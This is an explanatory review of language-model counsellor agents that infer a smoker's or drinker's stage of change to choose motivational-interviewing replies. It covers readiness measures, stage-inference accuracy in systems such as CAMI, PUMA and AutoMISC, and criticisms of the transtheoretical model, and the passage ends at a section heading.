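# Language-model counsellors and the stages of change: can a client's readiness guide motivational interviewing?

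## Motivational interviewing, the stages of change and dialogue policy

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style that helps people voice and strengthen their own reasons for changing a behaviour, such as smoking or heavy drinking. It began in addiction treatment and has since spread to general medicine, dentistry, social work and education. *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller, 2025) counts more than 2,000 controlled trials of MI. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues, 2026) describes its effects on substance use as small to moderate, and variable.

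Several research groups have built counsellor agents, in which a language model acts as the counsellor. Some of these agents estimate how ready a client is to change, use the estimate to place the client in one of five "stages of change", and choose a reply meant to move the client to the next stage. The stages come from a separate body of work, the transtheoretical model, which holds that people change in stages and that different activities help at different stages.

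### Two ideas from the early 1980s

MI grew out of a trial of behaviour therapy for problem drinkers. Supervisors rated the empathy of nine therapists, and those ratings accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in clients' drinking six months later. The behavioural procedures being compared did not differ in effect. In 1982 the psychologist William Miller took these data on sabbatical to the Hjellestad Clinic near Bergen, Norway, where the staff role-played their most difficult clients and had him respond. They kept interrupting to ask why he had chosen a particular question, or why he had repeated one thing the client said rather than another. In *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, Miller (2023) recalls that their questions drew out decision rules he had been following without knowing it. He published the rules in *Behavioural Psychotherapy* in 1983. MI thus began as an attempt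 to write down how a counsellor chooses the next reply, which anyone building a counsellor agent also has to work out.

James Prochaska and Carlo DiClemente first compared the leading schools of psychotherapy and drew from them ten "processes of change", things people do to change, which they described in *Transtheoretical therapy* (1982). When they asked smokers which processes they used, the smokers kept answering that it depended on when, and this answer led to the stages. *Stages and Processes of Self-Change of Smoking* (Prochaska and DiClemente, 1983), the study that made the stages known, grouped 872 people who were changing their smoking without treatment by stage. Smokers with no intention of quitting used eight of the ten processes less than any other group. Those thinking about quitting used information about smoking the most, and recent quitters relied on commitments, rewards and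 other people's help. But the groups contained different people, each questioned once, so the pattern does not show any one person moving from stage to stage.

The 1983 stages also differed slightly from today's. They included relapse but did not yet include preparation, and a contemplator was someone seriously thinking of quitting within the next year.

### What the counsellor listens for and what the counsellor does

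MI addresses ambivalence, the state of both wanting and not wanting to change. An ambivalent smoker has reasons to quit and reasons to continue, and the conflict between them makes it hard to decide. The counsellor listens for change talk, which is anything the client says in favour of changing, and sustain talk, which is anything said in favour of staying the same. Both often appear in a single sentence ("I know I should stop, but not this month").

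Preparatory change talk expresses desire ("I'd like to"), ability ("I could"), reasons ("I'd have more money") or need ("I have to"). Mobilising change talk is closer to action and expresses commitment ("I will"), activation ("I'm willing to try") or steps already taken ("I threw the packet out"). Sustain talk takes the same forms but favours staying the same. Miller treats the ratio of change talk to sustain talk as a working definition of ambivalence. He reports that this ratio is related to the chance of later change, and that sustain talk tends to predict outcomes better than change talk alone.

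This makes MI directional. The counsellor asks for change talk, repeats it and builds on it, rather than giving both sides equal time, because in experiments a full review of the pros and cons tended to lower ambivalent people's commitment to change. Carl Rogers, whose client-centred counselling gave MI most of its style, objected in principle to rewarding some kinds of client speech over others. Miller and Rollnick (2009), in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, accept that MI differs from Rogers's approach in this way, but add that the change has to serve the client's own interest and that MI cannot create a motivation the client does not have.

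Counsellors rely mainly on four basic techniques. An open question invites more than a yes or no ("What would you like to be different?"). An affirmation recognises an effort or a strength. A reflection gives back what the client said, either nearly word for word or, in a complex reflection, with a guess at the meaning behind it. A summary gathers several of the client's statements, and the counsellor can steer the conversation by choosing which ones to include. Counsellors also give information and advice, preferably after asking whether the client wants any.

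The moves serve four tasks, and the current textbook, *Motivational Interviewing* (2023) by Miller and Stephen Rollnick, gives each task a plain question:

- Engaging, or building a working relationship: "Can we walk together?"
- Focusing, or agreeing what to talk about: "Where are we going?"
- Evoking, or drawing out the client's own reasons: "Why would you go there?"
- Planning, or settling how to do it: "How will you get there?"

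Miller warns that this order is looser than it looks. Planning can mix with evoking, goals can shift, and a counsellor may need to engage the client again halfway through. Software tends to apply the order more rigidly. Borsari and colleagues, who built a smoking chatbot called TAMI, describe the tasks as a sequence. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, go further and divide evoking alone into three steps. Their simulated client, a language model playing a smoker, must voice both sides of its ambivalence, then produce clearly more change talk than sustain talk, before it will discuss next steps. It cannot skip a step or go back. The researchers call these steps "stages", which is unfortunate because they are unrelated to the stages of change.

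### The five stages of a person

The usual definitions follow Prochaska and Velicer (1997), in *The Transtheoretical Model of Health Behavior Change*.

| Stage | Where the person stands | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Precontemplation | Does not intend to change | No intention to act in the next six months |
| Contemplation | Intends to change but is in two minds | Within the next six months |
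| Preparation | Has a plan, and has usually taken some step in the past year | Within the next thirty days |
| Action | Has changed the behaviour enough to lower the risk of disease | Within the past six months |
| Maintenance | Keeps the change up and works to avoid relapse | For more than six months |

The *Detailed Overview* from the University of Rhode Island, the model's home institution, defines the stages in the table by intention before the change and by the time since the change after it. A smoker who cuts down from twenty cigarettes a day to five has not reached the action stage, because for smoking only complete abstinence counts. Some versions of the model add a sixth stage, termination, for people who feel no temptation at all, but fewer than one in five of the former smokers and drinkers in one study met that standard.

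Besides the stages, the model includes the processes of change, which are the ten activities already mentioned, among them consciousness raising (learning about the problem), self-liberation (committing oneself) and stimulus control (such as removing ashtrays). It also includes decisional balance, which is how a person weighs the pros of changing against the cons, and self-efficacy, which is the person's confidence in coping with tempting situations without slipping back. These parts are connected by the claim that particular processes have to come at particular stages for people to progress. Stage matching, the practice of giving people help designed for their current stage, rests on this claim. For example, Prochaska and Velicer would work on the pros with someone in precontemplation and leave the cons for later, because across twelve behaviours the pros rose between precontemplation and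 contemplation while the cons did not reliably change. Critics dispute both the stages and the benefit of matching.

The tasks of MI describe what two people are doing in a conversation, while the stages of change describe where one of them stands in a change that may take years. They are easy to confuse because both seem to lead from reluctance to a plan. A smoker who has already chosen a quit date still needs engaging in the first few minutes, and a smoker with no thought of quitting can still help to decide what the talk will be about. Tasks and stages also differ in timescale. Intention can shift in an afternoon, so a client might in principle pass from precontemplation to preparation within one session, but reaching maintenance takes half a year of changed behaviour.

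MI does not require the stages of change. Miller and Rollnick call the two approaches "kissing cousins who never married" and write that a counsellor need not assign a client to a stage before or during MI. They had already removed the stages model from their own half of the textbook's 2002 edition because readers kept confusing it with MI. But Forsberg and colleagues, including Miller, concede that the model seemed central to early descriptions of MI and that the reasons for playing it down have been unclear. Practitioners have continued to combine the two. In *The impact of motivational interviewing on relapse to substance use among women* (Oveisi, Stein and colleagues, 2020), the first session of MI groups at an Iranian drug treatment centre included working out each woman's stage of change. An agent that infers a stage therefore follows a common practice among practitioners, but adds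 a step that MI does not require.

### Dialogue policy and the loop

A dialogue policy is a rule for choosing the counsellor's next move based on the conversation so far. It can be written by hand or learned from data. The rules that Miller's Norwegian colleagues drew out of him amounted to an unwritten policy. TAMI's policy is simple enough to print as a table. Classifiers sort each message by topic, into one of 77 classes, and by the client's leaning, on a five-step scale from strong change talk to strong sustain talk. Each of the 385 combinations maps to a reflection written in advance. TAMI also makes a coarser check of readiness at the start of each conversation, then opens either an MI module or a quit plan.

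Agents that work with stages do something similar at every turn:

1. Estimate the client's readiness from what the client has said, perhaps with the help of a self-rating on a readiness ruler.
2. Assign a stage of change.
3. Choose a counsellor move that suits the stage, and word the reply.
4. Observe how the client answers.
5. Update the estimate and begin again.

Real systems merge or rearrange these steps. *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) skips the separate readiness score and prompts a language model to identify the stage from the conversation. It then uses a second prompt, which includes that stage, to select one or two MI strategies to guide the reply. CAMI uses only the first three stages because its goal is for the client to reach preparation.

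An invented case illustrates the loop. Dennis, a 52-year-old bus driver who smokes a pack a day, tells the agent in his first message that his daughter signed him up and that he feels fine. The agent estimates his readiness at two out of ten and places him in the precontemplation stage. Its policy for that stage favours reflection over advice, so it replies, "You feel fine, and this was your daughter's idea." Dennis answers that she may have a point, since the depot stairs leave him winded, but that his cigarette after a shift gives him his only ten minutes to himself.

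That answer gives one reason to change and one reason not to. The estimate rises to four, the stage becomes contemplation, and the policy calls for a reflection of both sides that ends on the change talk, followed by an open question. The agent tells Dennis that those ten minutes matter to him and that the stairs have begun to bother him, then asks what would be different if they didn't. Dennis writes that he could carry his grandson up, and that he really ought to stop.

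The agent now finds a reason and a need in one message, and no sustain talk. It raises the estimate to seven, assigns the preparation stage, and asks Dennis which day next week would suit him for quitting. "Hang on," Dennis writes, "I never said I was quitting. Not with the winter timetable." The agent lowers the estimate back to four, returns the stage to contemplation, and will respond next with a reflection.

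The loop cannot identify what went wrong in the third exchange, because two different faults would produce the same drop. The stage inference may have failed, because Dennis had mentioned neither a plan nor the next thirty days and so was never in preparation as the table defines it. Or he may have been close to preparation and been pushed back by a blunt question about dates, in which case the fault lies with the policy.

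Miller and Rollnick describe a trial of a single-session MI treatment for drug use, in which the manual told therapists to finish with a change plan whether or not the client was ready. This did no harm to about two-thirds of the clients. Their commitment language strengthened through the session, and as a group they stayed almost completely off drugs for the following year. Among the rest, commitment fell back to zero when planning began, and they went on using drugs often, though about half as often as before. Premature planning is an after-the-fact explanation, and those clients may have been less ready from the outset. The trial still suggests that timing matters, and that a counsellor could get it right without using stages, by noticing when the client's commitment weakens and dropping the plan.

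### Four assumptions

The loop works as intended only if four things are true. The first is that an agent can know the client's stage. The stage definitions depend on when the client intends to change, and a client may talk for half an hour without mentioning a date.

The second is that the best move depends on the stage. If the same reflection would work equally well for Dennis in precontemplation and in contemplation, there is no benefit in telling the two stages apart.

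The third assumption is that the move shifts the client. MI research offers some support for this. Miller cites correlational, sequential and experimental studies in which counsellors' responses altered the balance of change talk and sustain talk. But a change in how a client talks within a session is smaller than a change in stage.

The fourth is that the shift leads to changed behaviour. Borsari and colleagues report that a greater proportion of change talk is associated with a reduction in risky behaviour. This is encouraging, but people who were going to change anyway may be more likely to talk that way.

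An agent could help people even if the first two assumptions were false. Open questions and reflections may do some good at any stage, and a system that assigned stages at random would still produce them. So a good result for the whole agent is weak evidence for the loop. A more informative test would compare the agent with an otherwise identical one that doesn't infer stages.

Three instruments recur in the research. AnnoMI is a public set of 133 transcribed MI sessions, all staged for training videos. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) counts 110 as high quality and 23 as low quality. Professional therapists labelled what the counsellor and client are doing in each utterance. The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) is a manual for labelling every utterance in a session, including the client's change talk and sustain talk. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity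 code (MITI) scores how well a session keeps to MI, using overall ratings and counts such as the ratio of reflections to questions. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) treats a ratio of one as fair and two as good. MISC's client labels bear on the third assumption because they record how clients respond. MITI grades the counsellor, so a session can score well even if the client's behaviour does not change.

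## Measuring readiness and inferring the stage

An agent can estimate how ready a client is to change by asking, by counting what the client says for and against change, or by having a language model infer the stage from the conversation. These methods often give different results, so an agent that chooses its responses by stage may treat the same client differently depending on the method used.

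### Asking the client

The simplest way to assign a stage is to turn the stage definitions into questions. Smokers say whether they intend to quit within six months, whether they intend to quit within thirty days and, in most versions, whether they tried to quit in the past year. Those who answer yes to all three are in preparation, and any others who answer yes to the first are in contemplation. People who have already quit say how long ago they stopped.

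The questions take less than a minute, but they register change only when a client moves from one stage to another. A smoker who planned to quit in two years and now plans to quit in eight months has made considerable progress but is still in the same stage. Researchers sometimes number the stages and average them to get a more gradual measure. *Bloom* (2025), which compared exercise support with and without a language model, scored the stages from one for precontemplation to five for maintenance, and the group with the language model started at an average of 1.88. Averaging assumes that the steps between stages are equal in size, but they differ even in kind, since going from action to maintenance takes only the passing of six months and no change of mind.

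The readiness ruler measures readiness as a matter of degree. *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, 2025) gives the wording for smokers, who rate from 0 to 10 how important it is to them right now to stop, how confident they are that they would succeed if they started now, and how ready they are to start making a change.

Counsellors usually then ask why the client didn't choose a lower number. A client who said four can only explain why it isn't a two by giving reasons to change, so the answer is change talk. Asking why the number isn't higher would bring out the obstacles instead. The ruler is therefore a counselling technique as well as a measurement, and the follow-up question may change the client's readiness. To get a reading unaffected by that question, an agent should store the number before asking it.

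A client's ratings on the three rulers can also differ. Ali studied MIBot, a chatbot for smokers built at the University of Toronto. Before talking to its first fully generative version, 106 smokers gave average ratings of 5.7 for importance, 2.8 for confidence and 5.2 for readiness. Part of that gap arose because the researchers had mostly recruited people with low confidence. But the ratings also changed by different amounts. A week after the conversation, average confidence had risen by 1.7 points and readiness by only 0.3, which could easily be chance. Ali relies mainly on the confidence ruler because earlier studies found that it predicts quitting. An agent that stores only a readiness score cannot distinguish a smoker who wants to quit but expects to fail from one who feels able to quit but sees no reason to.

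Longer questionnaires have people agree or disagree with statements typical of each stage. The answers can yield a stage, usually the one whose statements the person agrees with most, or a composite score. You, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Alter egos alter engagement*, used a questionnaire with three scales and this formula:

composite readiness = contemplation + action − precontemplation

These measures can diverge widely, as the example of Dennis, the invented bus driver, shows. Suppose he fills in all of them one evening in October, having decided to quit in May, when the winter timetable ends. Suppose also that an agent reads scores of 0–3 on the rulers as precontemplation, 4–6 as contemplation and 7–10 as preparation, and that each scale of the questionnaire runs from −8 to +8.

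| Measure | Dennis's answer | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Staging questions | Will not quit within six months | Precontemplation |
| Importance ruler | 8 | Preparation |
| Confidence ruler | 3 | Precontemplation |
| Readiness ruler | 5 | Contemplation |
| Questionnaire | Precontemplation −3, contemplation 6, action −1 | Contemplation |

Dennis has answered honestly every time, but because May is seven months away, the staging questions group him with smokers who have no thought of quitting. Critics of the model call such time limits arbitrary. The composite score, which is contemplation plus action minus precontemplation, has a different problem, because it doesn't show whether a client has started to change. Dennis scores 6 + (−1) − (−3) = 8. Another client who scores −3 on precontemplation, 1 on contemplation and 4 on action also gets 8, although she is already working on the change and he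 is not.

A study by You and colleagues found a milder disagreement among real people. In it, 96 students talked to an animated chatbot about mental wellbeing, half as themselves and half in the role of someone they knew. Composite readiness rose significantly in both groups, but the stage rose significantly only among the students who spoke as themselves. This is weak evidence that the groups differed, because a direct comparison of their gains found no significant difference. Stage is a coarse measure, so a student can become somewhat readier without moving to the next stage. The students answered the second questionnaire straight after the conversation, before they could have done anything differently, so a rise in their scores could only reflect how they felt about changing.

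Asking still has an advantage over guessing, because the client knows things the agent does not. An agent could ask one short question to find out whether Dennis has a date in mind. But it cannot repeat a questionnaire after every message, and repeated questions about dates would soon feel like filling in a form. Between questions, it has to infer the client's readiness from what they say.

### Counting change talk

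Human coders who use MISC first divide each turn into utterances, then give each utterance a code. An utterance is a complete thought, which may be several sentences or part of one. Ali's version has 17 codes for clients. Eight are for change talk (seven kinds, from desire to taking steps, plus "other"), eight are for the matching forms of sustain talk, and one is for neutral talk, which includes plain facts such as how long someone has smoked.

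The codes do not correspond neatly to the stages. *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (2024) illustrates sustain talk with a smoker who has tried to quit before and found it too hard. A coder treats this as an argument against trying again, but in the staging questions a recent attempt counts towards preparation.

Researchers often summarise a session by its percentage change talk, which is change talk as a share of the client's change and sustain talk combined. A client with six utterances for change, three against and nine neutral scores 67%. Because the measure excludes neutral utterances, it can rest on little material. About half of what smokers said to MIBot was neutral.

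Coding by hand is slow, so Ali built AutoMISC to do it with a language model. One prompt divides the turns into utterances. A second classifies each client utterance as change talk, sustain talk or neutral, and a third assigns the exact code within that group. Ali tested the system on ten MIBot conversations containing 821 utterances, 241 of them from clients. According to the thesis, three undergraduates and a graduate student labelled the utterances and settled disagreements with the help of expert clinicians. But an earlier paper on MIBot, *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), describes the four annotators as two clinicians and two non-experts.

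With GPT-4.1, AutoMISC chose the right code out of 17 for 76% of client utterances, but its macro F1 was only 0.41. A code's F1 score, which runs from zero to one, is high only if AutoMISC was usually right when it assigned the code and found most of the utterances that should have had it. Macro F1 is the average over all codes, so rare codes count as much as common ones. AutoMISC did well on common codes and badly on rare ones, and the 241 utterances included very few examples of the rare codes. When AutoMISC only had to distinguish change, sustain and neutral talk, its macro F1 rose to 0.87 and its accuracy to 88%. Ali chose the best settings using the same 821 utterances, which probably inflates all these results a little.

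Fine distinctions matter for an agent that works with stages, because a client who expresses commitment is closer to preparation than one who expresses only desire. AutoMISC usually identifies whether a client is leaning toward or away from change, but it scores low on the full set of codes, so there is less reason to trust its results as a measure of how close the client is to acting.

Ali also compared AutoMISC with the expert labels in AnnoMI, the public set of transcribed sessions. They agreed on 77% of 4,817 client turns, with a kappa of 0.51. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where zero means none and one means perfect agreement. Only 52 turns were labelled change talk in one set and sustain talk in the other. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a turn was neutral, which is often unclear. A smoker who writes "my daughter worries about me" may be giving a reason to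 quit or just describing the daughter.

A listener might settle some of these cases from the tone of voice. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (2026) presents a method that codes patients' speech directly, without a manual transcript. This method could help a telephone counsellor, but a text-based agent receives only the words.

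### Hidden states behind the talk

The percentage of change talk in a session does not reflect its order, so a client who begins with excuses and ends with a promise can score the same as one who does the reverse. Lim, Jung and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating motivational interview quality using large language models and hidden Markov models*, analysed the client's utterances in sequence. They used 40 AnnoMI sessions, 30 of high quality and 10 of low quality, and gave GPT-4o each client utterance in turn with the conversation up to that point. GPT-4o labelled each utterance as change, sustain or neutral talk and scored it from −5 (strongly away from change) to +5 (strongly towards it).

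The scores went into a hidden Markov model, which treats them as signs of a state that can't be observed directly. The model had three states, called towards change, non-determined and away from change, and each tends to produce scores around its own average. The transition matrix gives the chance that a client in one state will stay there or move to another at the next utterance. An algorithm estimates the whole model from the sequence of scores. If a client in the "away" state has a probability *p* of staying there, the stay is expected to last 1/(1 − *p*) utterances. The client therefore resists for ten utterances on average when *p* is 0.9, and for two when *p* is 0.5.

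Clients moved freely between states in the high-quality sessions, but in the low-quality ones they tended to enter the "away" state and stay there. The researchers measured the distance between the two transition matrices as the square root of the summed squared differences between matching entries, which came to 1.54. When they shuffled the quality labels 1,000 times, the shuffled groups almost never differed by as much.

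They also tried to predict quality from the matrices. Single sessions were too short to give a stable matrix, so they drew 30 random groups of seven sessions from each quality level and predicted each group's level after training on the other groups. The results section gives an accuracy of 86%, and the abstract gives 80%. Both figures are probably too high. There were only ten low-quality sessions, so any two low-quality groups had at least four sessions in common, and the researchers had trained the classifier on most of the material they used to test it. When the researchers kept the original ratio of three high-quality groups to one low-quality group, the method recognised only 40% of the low-quality groups.

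The states also depend on which language model does the scoring. GPT-4o matched the expert labels on 74% of utterances, GPT-4 on 60% and Llama 3 70B on 49%. With GPT-4's scores, clients in low-quality sessions had only a 0.25 chance of staying in the "away" state, which would mean they left it almost at once. Lim and colleagues treat this as an error because it contradicts what clinicians expect of bad sessions. They may be right, but then they are using that expectation to choose which model to believe, so the data cannot also confirm it.

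Better human labels might be hard to get. Lim and colleagues report that when ten experts labelled the same seven AnnoMI transcripts, their kappa for client talk was 0.47. GPT-4o's kappa against the expert labels was 0.53. A language model can hardly agree with the expert labels much more than that if the experts disagree so often.

The study predicts the quality of the counselling but does not test whether a client in the "towards change" state was in fact readier to change. AnnoMI could not be used to test this, because its sessions are demonstrations and nobody in them was necessarily trying to give anything up. Lim and colleagues cite stronger evidence for the general idea from Bertholet and colleagues (2010), who applied hidden Markov models to brief counselling about alcohol. Clients who ended the session in a state leaning towards change were drinking less a year later than those who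 ended in one leaning away, whatever state they had started in.

### A language model names the stage

The most direct method is to give a language model the conversation and the definitions of the stages and ask it to choose a stage. Michelle Bak and Jessie Chin published an early test in *The potential and limitations of large language models* (2024). They gave 25 scenarios (one for each stage in each of five health topics) to ChatGPT, Google Bard and Llama 2, and judged whether the replies covered the processes of change that would take the person to the next stage.

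All three chatbots did well with people in preparation and reasonably well with those in action and maintenance. They failed to recognise precontemplation and contemplation, where their replies covered only about 20% to 30% of the relevant processes. In Neuroscience News' *Bridging Motivation Gaps*, Bak gives the example of someone with diabetes who resists exercising. That person might benefit from thinking about how the habit affects the people around them, but the chatbots offered little advice of that kind. Bak and Chin judged the advice, so a low score could mean that a chatbot misread the person or that it read the person correctly and gave standard advice anyway. The result mattered because MI was designed for the people the chatbots failed. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) presents CounselLLM, a model built to close this gap. All three chatbots are now several generations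 old, so the test is best read as a record of how earlier models performed.

Later tests produced much higher figures. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, had GPT-4 label the client's stage throughout 86 AnnoMI sessions, using only precontemplation, contemplation and preparation. Two people then reviewed the labels together and agreed on the correct ones. GPT-4's labels matched theirs 87.31% of the time. However, the reviewers could see GPT-4's labels, and in doubtful cases it is easier to accept a label than to replace it. If they had worked separately and without seeing those labels, the study could also have measured how often two people agree on a stage.

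The same group reported still better results for CAMI, the agent that uses an inferred stage to choose its MI strategies. It inferred the correct stage 93.32% of the time with GPT-4o and 88.56% with Llama 3.1 70B. The clients were simulated, so "correct" means that the agent named the stage the simulator had assigned.

The companion paper on client simulation describes how a simulator of this kind assigns the stage. Each client has a profile containing a motivation, some beliefs that stand in the way of change, and a preferred plan. The client leaves precontemplation when the counsellor mentions the right motivation and enters preparation when the counsellor has dealt with the beliefs. The simulator then chooses an action that suits the stage, such as denying the problem or hesitating, and writes the reply to match. If Dennis were such a client, with his grandson as the stored motivation,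 he would deny having a problem until the agent mentioned the grandson and would then start to consider change. CAMI uses the same three stages and has to recover the label from text that a language model wrote to express it. Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4o for the simulated clients, so in the better of the two results the same model wrote the clients' replies and inferred the stage from them. A score of 93% shows that the inference step works when clients follow the scheme, but real clients may contradict themselves, make jokes or talk about something unrelated.

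*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) re-tested CAMI's method and reported much lower figures. The test used 427 turns from sessions in the CAMI dataset, each labelled with a stage. CAMI's method named the right stage in 50.4% of them, a long prompt in 66.7%, and the researchers' new system, PUMA, in 68.9%. Guessing at random among three stages would give 33%. Part of the fall from 93% must come from the models, since Luo and colleagues used ones with eight billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-4o. The test material also changed, so the two causes cannot be separated. On AnnoMI, which uses a different scheme to label the client's state, PUMA was right 63.9% of the time.

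PUMA differs from CAMI in keeping a probability for each stage rather than a single answer. Before the client speaks, it has an expectation based on its previous estimate and the counsellor's last move. It then asks how likely the client's words would be from someone in each stage, and combines the two:

new probability of a stage ∝ expected probability × likelihood of the client's words in that stage

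This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence. Suppose the agent expects Dennis to be in precontemplation with a probability of 0.2, contemplation with 0.6 and preparation with 0.2. He then says he really ought to stop. If people in those stages would say this with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, multiplying each stage's two probabilities gives 0.02, 0.24 and 0.10. Dividing each product by their sum puts contemplation at about 67% and preparation at about 28%. An agent that considered only his latest words would choose preparation, which is how the agent in the invented case came to offer him a quit date. An agent that kept the probabilities would recognise a fair chance that he is not yet in preparation, and could ask him. PUMA prompts a language model instead of doing these calculations, so its probabilities are the model's estimates.

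PUMA's forecasts of the client's next stage improved as conversations went on, from 61% correct in the opening turns to 76% after the tenth, as one would expect if evidence accumulates. This is a problem for an agent because the forecasts are least accurate at the start, when a clumsy question is most likely to make the client disengage.

### Clients' own ratings

In these tests, no real client said whether the inferred stage was right. No published study appears to have compared the stage a language model inferred with the stage the client reported, even though many trials collect such reports.

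Ali's thesis comes closest, comparing what smokers said to MIBot with how their own ratings later changed. Ali scored mobilising change talk, such as commitment, as +2 and preparatory change talk, such as desire, as +1. The corresponding sustain talk scored −2 and −1, and everything else scored zero. Ali then fitted a straight line to each client's scores over the session, with a positive slope meaning that the client's talk moved towards change. Among the 106 smokers who used the first version of the chatbot, those with more positive slopes tended to gain more confidence in the following week, with a rank correlation of 0.28. Among 93 who used a second version, the correlation was 0.20 and narrowly missed significance.

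These correlations are weak. At 0.28, the slope accounts for about 8% of the variation in the smokers' ranks. The plain percentage of change talk correlated more strongly than the slope in the second group (0.28 against 0.20) but less strongly in the first. Ali ran ten such comparisons, and only the slope in the first group remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An agent also needs to know how ready a smoker is at a given moment before it can choose a reply, whereas the talk predicts a change in confidence.

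A direct test would be easy to run. Ali's group has released the data from the first MIBot study, in which smokers filled in the three rulers just before they started to talk. A language model could read the first few turns of each conversation and estimate those ratings. Even if the estimates were accurate, the inferred stage would depend on which ruler was used. A model that matched Dennis's importance rating exactly would place him two stages further on than his answers to the staging questions do.

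## Do people change in stages, and does matching help?

Even an agent that inferred every client's stage correctly would gain nothing from it if the stages did not describe how people change, or if help designed for a stage worked no better than other help. Researchers debated both possibilities for two decades before anyone built a language-model counsellor, and their evidence comes from human counsellors, posted letters and simple computer programs. People who start out readier to change tend to do better, but the few trials that directly tested matching help to a person's stage found no clear benefit.

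### West's case against the stages

In a 2005 editorial, *Time for a Change*, the psychologist Robert West called on researchers to abandon the transtheoretical model. His first objection was to the lines between stages. A smoker who means to quit in 29 days can be in preparation, while one who means to quit in 31 days is in contemplation, along with someone who plans to quit in five months. Intention and time since quitting are continuous, and dividing them at round numbers does not turn them into stages. In *Stages*, a guide to measuring the concept, Sutton calls such segments "pseudostages", a term borrowed from the psychologist Albert Bandura.

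West also doubted that most people have the stable plans that the staging questions ask about. A smoker may have no particular plan until asked to choose one on a questionnaire. The model also concentrates on conscious decisions, although habit and craving keep many people smoking regardless of what they have decided.

Two of West's other objections are directly relevant to counsellor agents. He saw no good evidence that moving someone one stage forward leads to lasting change later, so a programme that reports progress through the stages may have achieved nothing. He also thought the model could do harm, because a doctor who thinks a smoker is a precontemplator may not offer treatment that the smoker would have accepted.

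Sutton also finds logical faults in the staging questions. The most widely used questions for smoking require a quit attempt in the past year before anyone can be in preparation, so nobody can be in preparation for a first attempt. If Dennis, the invented bus driver, had never tried to quit, he could set a quit date for next Tuesday, buy nicotine patches and tell his daughter, and he would still count as a contemplator. The questions for breast screening define maintenance partly by intention, so a woman can go from contemplation to maintenance just by deciding to have her next mammogram.

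Better questions could fix some of this. Dutch researchers define the early stages by intention alone, which removes the problem with first attempts. *Measuring Stages of Change* (2013) accepts the criticism of the staging questions but argues that readiness is still better understood as stages than as a continuum, and favours a revised version, the social cognitive stage model.

Sutton sees promise in a rival theory, the precaution adoption process model, which has no time limits in its early stages. It separates people who have never thought about acting from those who are undecided, those who have decided against it, and those who have decided to act but have not yet done so. Clients often mention such decisions unprompted, so a language model could probably infer them more easily than whether a client intends to act within thirty days.

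### How long people stay in a stage

A stage has to last long enough to be worth acting on. Several studies that Sutton cites put the same staging questions to people twice within a short period, and their kappas ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. What this means for individual smokers depends on how often two answers would agree by chance:

agreement = chance agreement + kappa × (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that 40% of smokers are in precontemplation, 40% in contemplation and 20% in preparation. Two unrelated answers would then agree 36% of the time (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²). At a kappa of 0.83, about 89% of smokers would get the same stage both times. At 0.46, only 65% would, and the other 35% would appear to have changed stage between the two questionnaires.

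Some of that third may really have changed their minds, and others may have answered a vague question differently. Retesting cannot distinguish these cases, but an agent would need to handle them differently. It should keep updating its estimate if intentions shift quickly, but be slow to react to any single answer if the measure is noisy.

Assignments to stages may be quite noisy. Sutton notes that replacing "seriously thinking of quitting" with a phrase like "planning to quit" can greatly change how many smokers fall into each stage. One study he describes compared the staging questions with a "contemplation ladder", on which smokers rate themselves from 0 to 10. Of the smokers whom the questions placed in precontemplation, 49% scored in the ladder's contemplation range.

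### Quitting without a plan

Many people say they tried to quit smoking without preparing first, which doesn't fit the idea that people move through the stages in order. *To what extent do smokers plan quit attempts* (2005) asked smokers and ex-smokers to describe their most recent attempt in their own words. An attempt counted as planned if the person had set a future date, and unplanned if they suddenly decided not to smoke any more, including any cigarettes left in the packet. By this definition, 51.6% of attempts were unplanned, with rates of 67.1% among ex-smokers and 36.7% among people who still smoked.

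Since the ex-smokers' last attempt had succeeded, the gap suggests that sudden attempts work better. *"Catastrophic" pathways to smoking cessation* (West and Sohal, 2006) found the same pattern in a survey of about 1,900 smokers and ex-smokers in England. Nearly half of the attempts had begun as soon as the person decided to quit, and the odds of lasting at least six months were about 2.6 times as high for unplanned attempts as for planned ones. The title refers to catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how a small push can tip a system under tension into a very different state. On this account, a smoker's dissatisfaction builds over months or years until something minor, such as a cough or a price rise, sets off a sudden decision to quit.

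These surveys rely on memory, which probably makes unplanned attempts look more successful than they were, because people are more likely to forget an impulsive attempt that failed within hours than one that led to ten years without cigarettes. People may also forget how long they had been thinking about quitting, as one reader objected in a published reply to West and Sohal. Tobacco in Australia (2022), an online reference work, describes a four-country survey in which more than half of those who said they had quit on the spot also reported some planning beforehand. The same survey found no evidence that planning improved short-term success, so the safest conclusion is that planning makes less difference than the model implies, but it is much less certain that sudden attempts do better.

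Defenders of the model can answer that sudden quitters passed through contemplation and preparation in an afternoon, which the definitions allow. That answer makes the theory hard to test, because nobody observed those stages. It also makes the stages less useful in practice, because if a precontemplator might quit this evening, an agent that waits for signs of preparation before mentioning nicotine patches could miss the only useful moment.

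### Readiness predicts who will do well

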